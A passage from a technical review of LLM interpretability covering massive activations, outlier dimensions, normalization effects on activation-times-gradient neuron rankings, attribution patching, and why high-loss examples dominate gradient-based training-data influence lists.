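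*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that removing massive activations is harmless in some models, especially those whose feed-forward layers do not use gated linear units, a design in which one set of values multiplies another. Removal hurt Falcon-7B only moderately and Falcon-2-11B apparently not at all, and the study found no reliable way to tell in advance which models it would harm. In *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026), fixing the three most massive coordinates at zero or at their median in every layer raised the loss in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama, on a sample of only eight texts. This need not conflict with the set-to-mean result, because few tokens carry a massive value and a median over all tokens would therefore be an ordinary one.

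### How a constant value affects other tokens

A massive activation acts mainly through normalization. Before each attention or feed-forward block, most current models divide a token's vector by its root mean square (the square root of the average squared entry) and multiply each coordinate by a learned weight. If a vector has 4,096 entries, of which one is 2,500, one is −1,500 and the rest are around 0.2, its root mean square is about 46. Division turns the two large entries into 55 and −33 and shrinks the others to about 0.004. Without the two large entries, the others would have come out near 1. The small entries held nearly everything that distinguished this token from other tokens, so the next block receives almost the same vector whatever the token was.

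If the two large entries were ten times larger, they would still come out as 55 and −33. Once a massive activation dominates its vector, further growth has almost no effect on what the next block receives.

The attention block uses this near-constant vector as a fixed reference point. For each token, an attention head computes a weighted average of information from that token and the earlier ones, with weights that must add up to one. When none of those tokens is relevant, much of the weight goes to the tokens with massive activations, which are known as attention sinks. In GPT-2 Medium, Kaul and colleagues found that the first token received 52% of all attention. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys over 200 studies and reports that sinks are consistently tokens with little content, such as start markers and punctuation in text or background patches in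 images.

Sun and colleagues measured what these tokens contribute to the heads' output in LLaMA2-7B and found it nearly identical for every later token and across prompts. In effect, the heads add a constant to their output, like the bias term in a neural network layer. To test this, Sun and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 with an extra learned key and value in each head, which could supply such a constant directly. It performed as well as the standard model and developed no massive activations.

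Normalization divides a vector by its root mean square, which also divides the gradient flowing back through it. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) proposes that massive activations help stabilize training in this way, by shrinking the large gradients that build up at attention sinks. In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) tested whether gradients shrink this way by ablating large channels one at a time. The gradient's norm times the token's root mean square stayed between 0.89 and 0.95, so the two were roughly inversely proportional. But ablating the largest channel changed the root mean square by only about 5%, so the shrinkage depended on the large channels together. One channel may account for more in fully trained models, where a few channels are much larger than the rest. A large activation can therefore come with a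 small gradient, which complicates any score that multiplies the two.

### Outlier dimensions and frequent words

Outlier dimensions in the last layer have a more direct effect on the output. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, gave eight models 50,000 passages of 100 words and asked for the next token. They called a dimension an outlier if its median magnitude across the passages was among the largest 1% of all values in the layer. They then set either these dimensions or all the others to zero:

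| Model | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy, full model | Without outlier dimensions | With only outlier dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% | 4.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 28 | 46.6% | 41.9% | 1.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% | 1.2% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% | 7.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% | 1.3% |
| StableLM-2-12B | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% | 0.0% |
| OPT-13B | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% | 0.0% |
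| Gemma-2-9B | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% | 0.1% |

Removing the same number of random dimensions never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 points. In the first five models, the outlier dimensions favour common tokens. With only its 36 outlier dimensions left, Pythia-12B predicted "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 passages. Without them, it predicted 11,116 distinct tokens instead of the usual 7,504, because it defaulted to common words less often.

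Macocco and colleagues then split each candidate token's logit, its score before conversion to a probability, into the part from the outlier dimensions and the part from the rest. For tokens like "the", Pythia's 36 outlier dimensions contributed about as much as the other 5,084 combined. They added nearly the same amount, about 5, to the score of "the" even when the other dimensions outweighed them and the model predicted "States". Attributing a large share of the prediction "the" to the outlier dimensions is therefore correct, but their contribution would be much the same in any other context.

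The three remaining models don't fit this account. In OPT-13B and Gemma-2-9B, the outlier dimensions' contributions to the favoured tokens' logits nearly cancel, and removing those dimensions has little effect. StableLM-2-12B loses a lot of accuracy without its outlier dimensions, but they don't favour any particular token.

Earlier in the network, an outlier dimension may contribute little directly. In one of Qiu and colleagues' models, coordinate 304 was large at every token, but the learned weight applied to it after normalization was as low as 0.004, while most weights were close to 1. With that weight, an entry 100 times the typical size would come out at 0.4 times the typical size. Such an entry mainly increases the root mean square, which scales down all the other entries. In the last layer, by contrast, Macocco and colleagues found unusually large normalization weights on many outlier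 dimensions in several models. The size of an activation in the residual stream is therefore a poor guide to its direct contribution unless one also knows the weight that follows.

### How massive activations form

Several studies from 2026 trace massive activations to one or two early feed-forward layers. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) located the jump in activation size at layer 7 in Qwen3-4B, after which the first token's vector pointed in nearly the same direction for every input. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that a single coordinate of the responsible layer's input triggers the jump when its value is extreme enough.

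*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) explains why massive activations so often occur at the first token. The feed-forward layer multiplies two projections of its input, so a few output coordinates grow with the square of the input's alignment with one particular direction. The first token has no earlier tokens to attend to, so attention applies the same fixed transformation to it in every prompt, and this pushes it towards that direction. In seven models, over 98% of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first, but rarely did so later in the text. A massive activation at the first token therefore mostly reflects the token's position and very little of its meaning. Near the end of the network, other layers cancel the massive values by adding equally large ones of the opposite sign.

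Which channels become massive depends partly on the random seed used in training. McClendon and colleagues compared three copies of Pythia-410m trained from different seeds and found no overlap among their three largest channels. In the copy they followed over time, the three channels that ended up largest had been the top three since about step 4,000 of 143,000. The peak size varied roughly with the inverse square root of weight decay, a training setting that shrinks the parameters slightly at every step. Quadrupling the weight decay would therefore roughly halve the peak.

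### Training models without them

If the size of a massive activation indicated its importance to the model, we might expect better models to have larger ones. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained versions of a seven-billion-parameter model, changing one thing at a time. The sink ratio in the table measures how widespread attention sinks are.

| Change from the standard model | Perplexity | Largest activation | Sink ratio |
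|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 3,818 | 46.0% |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 12,275 | 33.8% |
| Twice as much training text | 9.5 | 1,848 | 63.3% |
| Extra normalization after each block | 9.8 | 520 | 44.7% |
| Normalization replaced by a function applied to each entry separately | 10.0 | 153 | 61.0% |
| Learned gate on each attention channel | 10.0 | 202 | 4.5% |

The model with the largest activations had the worst perplexity, while the model trained on twice as much text had smaller activations and the best perplexity. Extra normalization cut the largest activation by 86% but left attention sinks almost as common. Kaul and colleagues reached a similar result by changing the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates. Their version of the Adam optimizer removed the outliers with no loss of performance.

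Setting a massive activation to zero in a finished model therefore measures how much that model depends on it, and a model trained differently may not need it. But preventing large activations can make training worse. When Qiu and colleagues replaced normalization with the same kind of entry-by-entry function in a two-billion-parameter model, training was stable only at a much lower learning rate, and the final loss rose from 1.964 to 2.216. Capping activations at 100 made training fail, but with learned gates in the attention layers, even a cap of 10 raised the loss by only 0.003.

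Some researchers still argue that massive activations have a necessary function. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rise of massive activations during training closely tracks the model's resistance to adversarial changes in the token embeddings, though this correlation doesn't establish that one causes the other. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (Vemula, 2026) splits the residual stream in two, with one stream for intermediate work and a protected one from which the model reads its answer. An outlier still formed in the protected stream, in models of 160 million and 290 million parameters, which suggests that massive activations don't exist only because one stream has to do both jobs. In the larger model, the largest coordinate's average magnitude was 7.0 times the median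 coordinate's, compared with 28.3 times in a standard model. The outlier was 3.4 times as large at the first token as on average.

Vemula takes this as evidence that the model relies on the outlier, but two other measurements in the study weaken that reading. In the standard 290-million-parameter model, the outlier was about the same size at the first token as elsewhere (a ratio of 1.01), so it looks more like an outlier dimension than a massive activation. Normalizing the queries and keys, the vectors that determine the attention weights, reduced the outlier to 6.8 times the median and the first-token ratio to 0.13, while perplexity stayed about the same.

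## What do outlier activations do to neuron rankings?

An outlier activation is very large, but normalization can make its gradient very small, so their product could be too high, too low or about right. For a single normalization layer, we can work out which using algebra.

### Scores that add up to zero

Take one token's vector x, with entries x₁, x₂ and so on, and suppose the output f depends on it only after division by its root mean square, r. Doubling every entry doubles r as well, so the output stays the same. The rate of change along the vector's own direction is therefore zero:

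x₁ × ∂f/∂x₁ + x₂ × ∂f/∂x₂ + … = 0

The left side is the sum of all the activation-times-gradient scores. To see how the total divides up, write yᵢ = xᵢ/r for the normalized entries and gᵢ for the output's gradient with respect to yᵢ. Then

score of xᵢ = yᵢgᵢ − sᵢ × (y₁g₁ + y₂g₂ + …)

where sᵢ is the coordinate's share of the vector's squared norm. The first term is the coordinate's direct contribution. The second is its part in enlarging r, which shrinks every entry. A coordinate that dwarfs the rest has a share close to 1, so it takes almost the whole correction, and its score is minus the sum of all the other scores.

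Let x = (100, 1, 1), and let the output be y₂ + y₃. Then r is about 57.7 and the output is about 0.035. The two small coordinates score about 0.017 each and the large one scores about −0.035, so the large coordinate ranks first by absolute value even though the output doesn't include y₁.

The negative score is correct for small changes, because raising the large coordinate slightly increases r and lowers the output. It is unreliable for larger changes. The table assumes that the large coordinate averages 100 across inputs and the small coordinates average 0.

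| Measurement | Large coordinate | Each small coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Activation × gradient | −0.035 | 0.017 |
| Fall in output when set to zero | −2.41 | 0.017 |
| Fall in output when set to its mean | 0 | 0.017 |

Setting the large coordinate to zero raises the output from 0.035 to 2.45, about 70 times the change that the score predicts. Setting it to its mean changes nothing, so the score is wrong in that case too. Sun and colleagues found the same pattern in LLaMA2, where zeroing the massive activations ruined the model's performance and fixing them at their means barely affected it.

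The score also doesn't show whether the output includes the large coordinate. If the output were y₁ + y₂ + y₃ instead, it would be about 1.77, with 1.73 coming from the large coordinate, but that coordinate's score would still be about −0.034.

Integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline makes this worse. The output is the same at almost every point on the line from x to zero. It changes only where the vector is so short that the small constant used to prevent division by zero in the normalization formula begins to matter. With that constant at 0.00001, the large coordinate in the first example scores about −0.33 and the small ones about 0.18 each. The scores now add up to the output, as the method guarantees, but the score of the large, unread coordinate is nearly ten times the output in magnitude.

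*XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) proved a version of the zero-sum result for LayerNorm, which subtracts the vector's mean before rescaling. If V is the variance of the entries and ε the small constant, the scores entering the layer add up to ε/(ε + V) times the scores leaving it. This fraction is usually tiny, an effect the paper calls "relevance collapse".

In a whole transformer, the scores sum to almost exactly zero only at the final normalization layer. At earlier normalization layers, the unnormalized vector also stays in the residual stream, where later layers add their outputs to it. Doubling the vector would change its size relative to those outputs, so the scores need not cancel.

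Most rankings score neurons in the feed-forward layers. Each neuron adds its activation times a fixed vector to the residual stream, and its score is the dot product of what it adds and the gradient. A neuron that added the 100 to the first coordinate would therefore score −0.035, whereas one that added all three entries would score zero, even though removing it would set every entry to zero.

A massive activation also affects the other neurons at its token. *Observable Propagation* (2023) derives that the gradient through LayerNorm shrinks as the norm of the input vector grows, so one huge entry scales down the gradients of everything else that reaches the output through that layer. This changes comparisons between tokens, though it need not change the order of neurons at that token. *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), for instance, takes each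 neuron's highest score over all token positions, and tokens with massive activations would be less likely to supply that score.

Ali and colleagues address this by treating the normalizer as a constant when computing the gradient. In the example with the unread coordinate, the scores become 0, 0.017 and 0.017, which add up to the output. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that a similar rule works for division by the root mean square. To test their method, Ali and colleagues ranked words in texts and nodes in graphs, then added them to an empty input in that order to see how quickly the correct prediction appeared. Holding the normalizer constant improved the ranking on all nine datasets, for example from 0.847 to 0.907 on film review sentiment, where random order scored 0.664. They did not test neurons. Holding the normalizer constant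 also hides the largest effect in the table, because the coordinate whose removal multiplies the output by 70 gets a score of zero.

### Ranking by activation alone

Some methods score neurons without using the gradient. *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2021) includes an early comparison that shows how this can go wrong. The researchers looked for the neurons that BERT, a model that fills in missing words, uses to recall facts such as the capital of Ireland. Their method applied integrated gradients to one neuron at a time, moving its activation from zero to its actual value in 20 steps. The rival method used the activation itself as the score. For both methods, they kept only neurons that scored highly for most phrasings of a fact. They set the thresholds so that each relation averaged between two and five neurons per fact.

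| Measurement | Integrated gradients | Activation alone |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons per fact | 4.13 | 3.96 |
| Shared by two facts with the same relation | 1.23 | 2.85 |
| Shared by two facts with different relations | 0.09 | 1.92 |
| Change in probability of the answer, neurons set to zero | −29.03% | −1.47% |
| Change in probability of the answer, activations doubled | +31.17% | −1.27% |

Nearly half of the neurons that the activation ranking picked for a fact about capitals, for example, would also be picked for a fact about manufacturers. Dai and colleagues also measured activations on sentences from the web. The neurons chosen by activation had an average activation of 2.47 on sentences that mentioned both halves of the fact and 2.24 on random sentences, so they were active most of the time. The neurons chosen by integrated gradients averaged 0.49 on sentences that mentioned both halves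 and −0.02 on random ones.

This is good evidence against ranking by activation size, but not against multiplying activation by gradient, because the winning method does that with an averaged gradient. It also doesn't show how much each factor contributes, since Dai and colleagues had no gradient-only ranking. In the Llama-3.1-8B comparison described earlier, Shilov and colleagues found that activation alone did poorly even after standardizing, with coverage of 2.53%, slightly below the shuffled control's 2.91%.

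Some methods still rank neurons without gradients. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) multiplies a neuron's activation by the norm of its output vector, which gives the length of the vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream. The paper argues that gradients can be noisy and depend on a particular target response, and it checks the selected neurons by masking them. But because the score does not depend on the target, a neuron that adds a long vector gets the same score for two possible outputs to the same input, even if later layers use that vector for only one of them.

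### A few coordinates that dominate similarity

Researchers often compare two tokens by the cosine similarity of their hidden vectors. Like an attribution score, cosine similarity is computed from products, one per coordinate, so one large coordinate can outweigh the rest even after division by the norms.

*All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) splits cosine similarity into the contribution of each coordinate for four language models with 768 coordinates each. In the eleventh of XLNet's 12 layers, a single coordinate contributed 99.6% of the average similarity between random tokens. In XLNet's last layer, the leading coordinate averaged 180, while the others averaged −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. In two older sets of word vectors, which give a word the same vector in every context, no coordinate contributed more than about 11%.

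A large but constant coordinate would raise all the similarities and leave their order mostly intact. To test whether the leading coordinate affected the order, Timkey and van Schijndel removed it and measured how well the remaining 767 coordinates predicted the original similarities. Those coordinates explained 2.8% of the variance in XLNet's last layer and 4.6% in BERT's eleventh, so the leading coordinate had almost entirely determined which tokens counted as similar in those layers.

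The models' predictions depended far less on these coordinates than cosine similarity did. Timkey and van Schijndel set each coordinate in the late layers to zero in turn and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed. In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the coordinates that dominated similarity had almost no effect. The mismatch was milder in BERT. Across the models, zeroing a dominant coordinate often changed the predictions more than zeroing an ordinary one, so size carried some information about importance, though far less than the dominant coordinates' share of the cosine suggested.

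Their most successful remedy was to standardize each coordinate. This made the similarities agree better with human judgements of word similarity in every layer except the early ones of BERT. Subtracting only the mean also helped in most cases, but failed in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant coordinates have very large variances as well as large means.

### Outliers the model cannot do without

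He, Zou and colleagues (2026) describe the opposite case in *Less is MoE*, a study of model compression. They looked for neurons they could remove from mixture-of-experts models. The feed-forward layers in these models consist of many small networks called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. The team scored each neuron by its Fisher importance, which is the squared gradient of the log-probability of the correct text with respect to the neuron's weights, averaged over sample texts.

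Setting the 12 highest-scoring of Qwen1.5-MoE's 1.35 million neurons to zero reduced accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 35.9% to 0.8%. Accuracy fell from 32.6% to 4.3% on HumanEval, a programming test, but only from 59.3% to 53.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. These 12 neurons had average activations between 7 and 450 times the median.

He and colleagues warn that this match between score and size follows partly from how the score is calculated. The gradient for one of a neuron's output weights equals the neuron's activation times the gradient arriving from later layers. Squaring it also squares the activation, so a neuron that is 100 times as active gets a term 10,000 times as large if the later gradient is the same. The gradients for the neuron's input weights don't include its activation as a factor. Among the 12 neurons, the rank correlation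 between Fisher importance and activation was 0.91, but He and colleagues don't count this as independent confirmation.

He and colleagues nevertheless argue that the factor is useful because it favours outliers that the model needs. The ablation supports this, as does a measurement of attention. Masking the 12 neurons reduced attention to the first token by about 70% in the middle layers, where it is normally strongest. Removing about 4% of all neurons, chosen from those with low scores on every task, left attention to the first token essentially unchanged. They did not mask other neurons with equally large activations, so masking any sufficiently large outliers might have had the same effect.

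The ranking worked well as a guide to compression, since the model needs these 12 neurons, but it would mislead anyone looking for the neurons behind mathematical ability. Although He and colleagues computed the scores on mathematics problems, masking the neurons also damaged programming, and many of the answers were blank or repeated the prompt. They propose that the neurons help keep attention stable over long answers, whereas a multiple-choice question needs only one token. They masked the neurons only by setting them to zero. Fixing each neuron at its mean would show whether the model needs its activation to vary or just needs a constant value.

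### How often are gradient-based rankings misled?

The normalization result is algebraic, and the faulty rankings and similarities in the studies by Dai and colleagues and by Timkey and van Schijndel involved no gradients. Neither directly shows that outliers often push irrelevant neurons to the top of an activation-times-gradient ranking. A direct test would compute the ranking twice, changing only the baseline of the outliers, and then ablate the neurons that entered or left the top places. Nobody seems to have published such a test, so we don't know how often the problem occurs.

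Shilov and colleagues provide the closest measurement. They found that 17 of the roughly 430,000 neurons in the first 30 layers of Llama-3.1-8B were among the five highest-scoring in their layer on more than a fifth of prompts. They called these neurons "always on" and removed them from the groups they had found. They also corrected for how often each neuron scored highly when deciding which neurons belonged together, since two neurons that score highly on many prompts will often appear together by chance.

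But they left the always-on neurons active when they tested whether a group could sustain a prediction by itself. One group of six neurons makes the model continue "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. Those six neurons plus four always-on ones, out of 86,016 in the same six layers, were enough to preserve most of the predictions. A neuron may appear in many rankings because its activations are large or because most predictions need what it does, and the count of 17 doesn't show which.

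Activation-times-gradient can fail badly on benchmarks, but the scores don't reveal the cause. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) compares methods for ranking attention heads and feed-forward layers by how well the top-ranked components preserve the model's behaviour. On four grammar tasks, activation-times-gradient scored 1.10 to 1.26, nearly matching integrated gradients at 1.10 to 1.27. On all four arithmetic tasks it scored 0.14, while integrated gradients scored 0.91 to 1.20. Outliers could produce these low scores, but so could a flat stretch in the function, where the gradient is zero even though the component matters.

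### Mean baselines and standardized activations

Using a neuron's mean activation μ as its baseline changes its score from h × ∂M/∂h to (h − μ) × ∂M/∂h. The largest massive activation in LLaMA2-7B averages 2,557, so at a value of 2,600, subtracting the mean shrinks the first factor from 2,600 to 43. The mean has to come from comparable tokens, because if one token in a thousand has a value of 2,500 and the rest are near zero, the mean over all tokens is about 2.5, and subtracting it only reduces 2,500 to 2,497.5. Even with a suitable mean, a massive activation usually lies much further from its baseline than an ordinary activation does.

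The mean has a theoretical drawback as well. Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a post recommending integrated gradients for the inside of networks, points out that applying a layer to the mean of its inputs need not give the mean of its outputs. Suppose a neuron computes h = x², and x is equally often 1 and −1. The mean of x is 0, which would give h = 0, but h is always 1. With means as baselines, the earlier layer contributes 1 to h, but h contributes nothing to later layers because it always equals its mean. A baseline of zero can cause the same problem with functions that don't map zero to zero, and Apollo Research concludes that it has no principled way to choose a baseline. A commenter on the post objected to the premise that contributions should add up.

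As with input features, standardizing a neuron's activation gives the same score as a mean baseline if the gradient is also per standard deviation, but not if the gradient stays in its original units. Suppose neuron A has a mean of 10, a standard deviation of 2, an activation of 12 and a gradient of 0.1, and neuron B has a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 0.5, an activation of 1 and a gradient of 0.3.

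| Score | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Activation × gradient | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Mean baseline | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Standardized activation × gradient per standard deviation | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Standardized activation × original gradient | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The first three rows estimate the effect of replacing the activation with zero or with its mean. The last row favours neurons that vary little. It doesn't estimate the effect of any replacement, but it might still be a useful ranking. Dividing by the standard deviation changed Timkey and van Schijndel's results because cosine similarity involves no gradient to cancel the change of scale.

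Subtracting the mean also removes contributions that are real but constant, such as the boost that Pythia-12B's outlier dimensions give to "the" in almost any context.

### Comparing two prompts

A baseline can also come from a second prompt. In activation patching, a researcher runs a model on two prompts that differ in one detail, copies one activation from the first run into the second, and measures how far the output moves. Attribution patching, which Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced, estimates the same effect with a gradient:

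score = (h − h′) × ∂M/∂h′

Here h and h′ are the neuron's activations on the first and second prompts, and the gradient comes from the second run. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every component. Nanda estimates that this is about 30,000 times faster than patching each attention head at each position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL.

His main example pairs "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" with a version in which Mary gives the bag. Any activation that is the same for both prompts (h = h′) scores zero, however large it is. A massive activation at the first token cancels exactly, because a model that processes text from left to right computes it before reaching the changed word. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the method to single neurons. A neuron scores high only if its activation differs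 between the prompts and the output is sensitive to that difference.

The scores can only reveal neurons whose activations differ between the two prompts. Both of Nanda's prompts require the model to recognise English and to expect a name, so neurons that do only these things score zero. An outlier that does differ between the prompts still has an advantage because of its size. For example, a massive activation at a full stop after the changed word could differ by a hundred, while an ordinary activation differs by a fraction of one.

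The estimate is also a straight-line approximation. In GPT-2 Small, Nanda found it good for attention heads and most layer outputs, but bad for the first feed-forward layer and the residual stream as a whole. He attributes this partly to LayerNorm, whose derivative is zero along the direction of its input vector. In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) compared attribution patching with real patching on 100 pairs of similar prompts. For the feed-forward outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation between the two was 0.006. It rose to 0.956 when they replaced the gradient with one that holds the normalizer constant and makes similar changes to attention and the activation functions.

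Because they changed all these rules together, the improvement doesn't show how much of the error came from normalization. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* tested this more specifically by comparing GPT-2 Small with a version that works without LayerNorm. Contrary to expectation, attribution patching was no more accurate in the version without LayerNorm. At least in this small model, other nonlinear parts seem to cause enough error by themselves to keep attribution patching inaccurate.

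According to the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), researchers usually run causal tests on the components that a gradient-based ranking selects. These tests will expose an outlier that ranks highly but has no effect on the output. They can't recover a neuron the ranking missed, such as one whose large contribution lies along the residual stream's own direction and so has a gradient near zero. Nanda therefore considers missed components the more serious error. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) identified two ways that attribution patching misses components and modified the method to address both.

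## Why do the same high-loss training examples head so many influence lists?

A disproportionately large activation could distort a neuron's score. A training example's score is instead the dot product of two gradients, the query's and the example's, with no activation factor. For a given query, only the example's gradient varies, and its length depends heavily on how badly the model predicts that example, whatever the query is.

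### From loss to gradient size

Logistic regression, a model with one weight per input feature, shows the connection exactly. Let the label y be 1 or −1. The model computes a margin m = y × (w · x), which is positive when the model favours the correct label, and the loss is log(1 + exp(−m)). Write e for the prediction error, which is 1 minus the probability the model gives to the correct label. The slope of the loss with respect to the margin is −e, and the gradient of the margin with respect to the weights is yx. The chain rule multiplies the two:

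∇L = −e × y × x, and so ‖∇L‖ = e × ‖x‖

The loss equals −log(1 − e), where e is the error, so a higher loss always means a larger error and, for inputs of equal length, a longer gradient. Error is almost proportional to loss while the loss is small. Losses of 0.001 and 0.01 give errors of about 0.001 and 0.01, whereas losses of 3 and 10 give 0.95 and 0.99995. Since the error can't exceed 1 but can fall to a millionth, if some gradients are thousands of times longer than others for equally long inputs, it is because well-learned examples have almost no gradient left.

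The dot product of a query gradient and a training gradient is then the product of the two errors and the dot product of the two inputs, with a minus sign if the labels differ. The query's error is the same throughout its list, so we can drop it. Take two training examples with the same label as the query, and let all the inputs have a norm of 1:

| | Outlier | Close match |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 3.00 | 0.01 |
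| Error | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| Cosine with the query's input | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Score (error × cosine) | 0.095 | 0.009 |

The outlier scores more than ten times as high as the close match, and it would still score higher if its cosine were only 0.01. The same factor of 0.95 also multiplies its score for every other query. For a query with the opposite label, its score is negative, which puts it near the bottom of the list, among the most harmful examples. A long gradient therefore tends to put an example near one end of many lists.

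Influence functions put the inverse Hessian between the two inputs but keep the error as a factor. Koh and Liang noted in 2017 that this factor gives high-loss examples more influence, and that outliers can dominate the model's parameters.

In a neural network, the chain rule still splits the training gradient into two factors, the slope of the loss with respect to the network's output and the gradient of that output with respect to the parameters. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, prove that for a network with a single output, a lower loss always means a gentler slope if the loss is strictly convex and either always decreasing or symmetric around zero. Logistic loss and squared error both meet these conditions. A decreasing convex curve flattens as it falls, so its slope is gentler where the loss is lower,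 and a symmetric convex curve consists of two mirror-image halves with this same property.

The theorem does not cover the second factor, which varies between examples for other reasons. The theorem can also fail when there are several classes. Suppose a ten-class model gives the correct class a probability of 0.4 on one example and puts the remaining 0.6 on a single wrong class, so the first factor has a norm of 0.85. On another example, the model gives the correct class 0.3 and spreads the remaining 0.7 evenly over the nine wrong classes. The second example has the higher loss, but its first factor has a smaller norm, 0.74.

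### Does the top-ranked example resemble the query?

Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations*, tested how large gradients affect which training examples top the list. They used six datasets: MNIST, small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10), questions, news headlines, and two tables of measurements. They trained logistic regression and at least one neural network on each dataset, using between 423 and 6,000 training examples, and repeated every experiment ten times.

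The same-class test checked, for up to 500 queries, whether the top-ranked training example belonged to the class that the model predicted for the query. A failing explanation has the form "this is a cat because that was a dog". The same-subclass test used a model trained to distinguish two groups, formed by merging the original classes at random. The top-ranked example had to share the query's original class, which the model had never seen as a label.

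| Score | Same class | Same subclass |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.701 | 0.403 |
| Relative influence | 0.779 | 0.659 |
| Cosine of hidden layers, no gradient | 0.871 | 0.738 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.996 | 0.753 |

To explain the failures, Hanawa and colleagues write each dot-product score as the product of two feature vectors. For Grad-Dot, the plain gradient dot product, these are the gradients themselves. For influence functions, they are the gradients after multiplication by the inverse square root of the Hessian. Let i be a suitable training example and j an unsuitable one. Then j is certain to outrank i whenever

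‖i‖ < ‖j‖ × cos(query, j)

The cosine of i is at most 1, so the inequality can leave it out and still guarantee that j ranks above i, even if i matches the query perfectly. An example with 50 times the norm of a perfect match outranks it with any cosine above 0.02.

On CIFAR-10 with a small convolutional network, influence functions and Grad-Dot selected only the very few training images with extremely large norms as the most relevant. The same images came up for queries of many different classes. In the news data, for a headline about a poll that put John Kerry ahead in California, influence functions chose a sports headline about the death of a Greek judo athlete, while gradient cosine chose a headline about another Kerry poll.

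The averages hide large differences between datasets. These are some of the same-class results:

| Dataset and model | Influence functions | Relative influence | Gradient dot product | Gradient cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional network | 0.09 | 0.82 | 0.30 | 0.99 |
| News headlines, recurrent network | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional network | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
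| CIFAR-10, logistic regression | 0.09 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If one training example headed every list, it would share a class with about a tenth of the queries in the two ten-class datasets and a quarter of those in the four-class news data. Influence functions have success rates very close to these, but choosing examples at random would give the same rates. Relative influence fixes most of the problem on MNIST and the news headlines.

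Relative influence hardly helps on CIFAR-10, so something other than size must also be wrong there. The Hessian is a plausible cause, since relative influence uses it and gradient cosine doesn't. According to the survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), the constant that researchers add to the Hessian's diagonal is hard to tune and can itself introduce substantial error.

### Resemblance is not the same as influence

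Sharing a class with the test example makes a training example a plausible explanation to a reader, but doesn't show that it influenced the prediction. Hanawa and colleagues agree that their two class tests measure plausibility, and defend them on the grounds that people stop trusting a model whose explanations look absurd. They checked faithfulness to the model separately by randomizing its weights, and all the gradient-based scores passed, including influence functions. They did not retrain without the selected examples, so we don't know whether the judo headline affected the prediction about Kerry.

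Gradient cosine also has an advantage in the same-class test because the gradient depends on the label. Hanawa and colleagues show that in multi-class logistic regression, the gradient cosine is the cosine of the two inputs multiplied by the cosine of the two vectors of prediction errors. The second cosine can be negative only when the labels differ. Gradient cosine's near-perfect success therefore comes partly from the formula, which would also explain why Grad-Dot scored 1.00 for logistic regression on CIFAR-10 despite keeping the norms. The same-subclass test is more informative, since the error vectors alone did no better than chance, but gradient cosine beat the cosine of the hidden layers there by only 0.753 to 0.738.

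Koh and Liang provide evidence that removing the loss factor can make a score less accurate. They trained a logistic regression model to distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s and compared the full influence formula with versions missing one part. Without the loss factor, many training images scored high even though their influence under the full formula was near zero. Without the inverse Hessian, every training image of a 7 seemed to help the model recognise a 7, while the full formula identified many 7s as harmful. These comparisons treat the full formula as correct, and its predictions did closely match leave-one-out retraining in their ten-digit model.

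A high-loss example that looks unlike the query, or has a different label, can therefore be correctly ranked high, even though it is useless as a similar case to show a user. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) uses gradient cosine mainly because tests by Hanawa and colleagues suggested that people would find its top-ranked examples meaningful.

In language models, even the resemblance may be superficial, because gradient similarity tends to follow the format of the answers. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* found that a method using this similarity to select training data picked a disproportionate number of examples in the target task's format.

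### Influential examples with almost no loss

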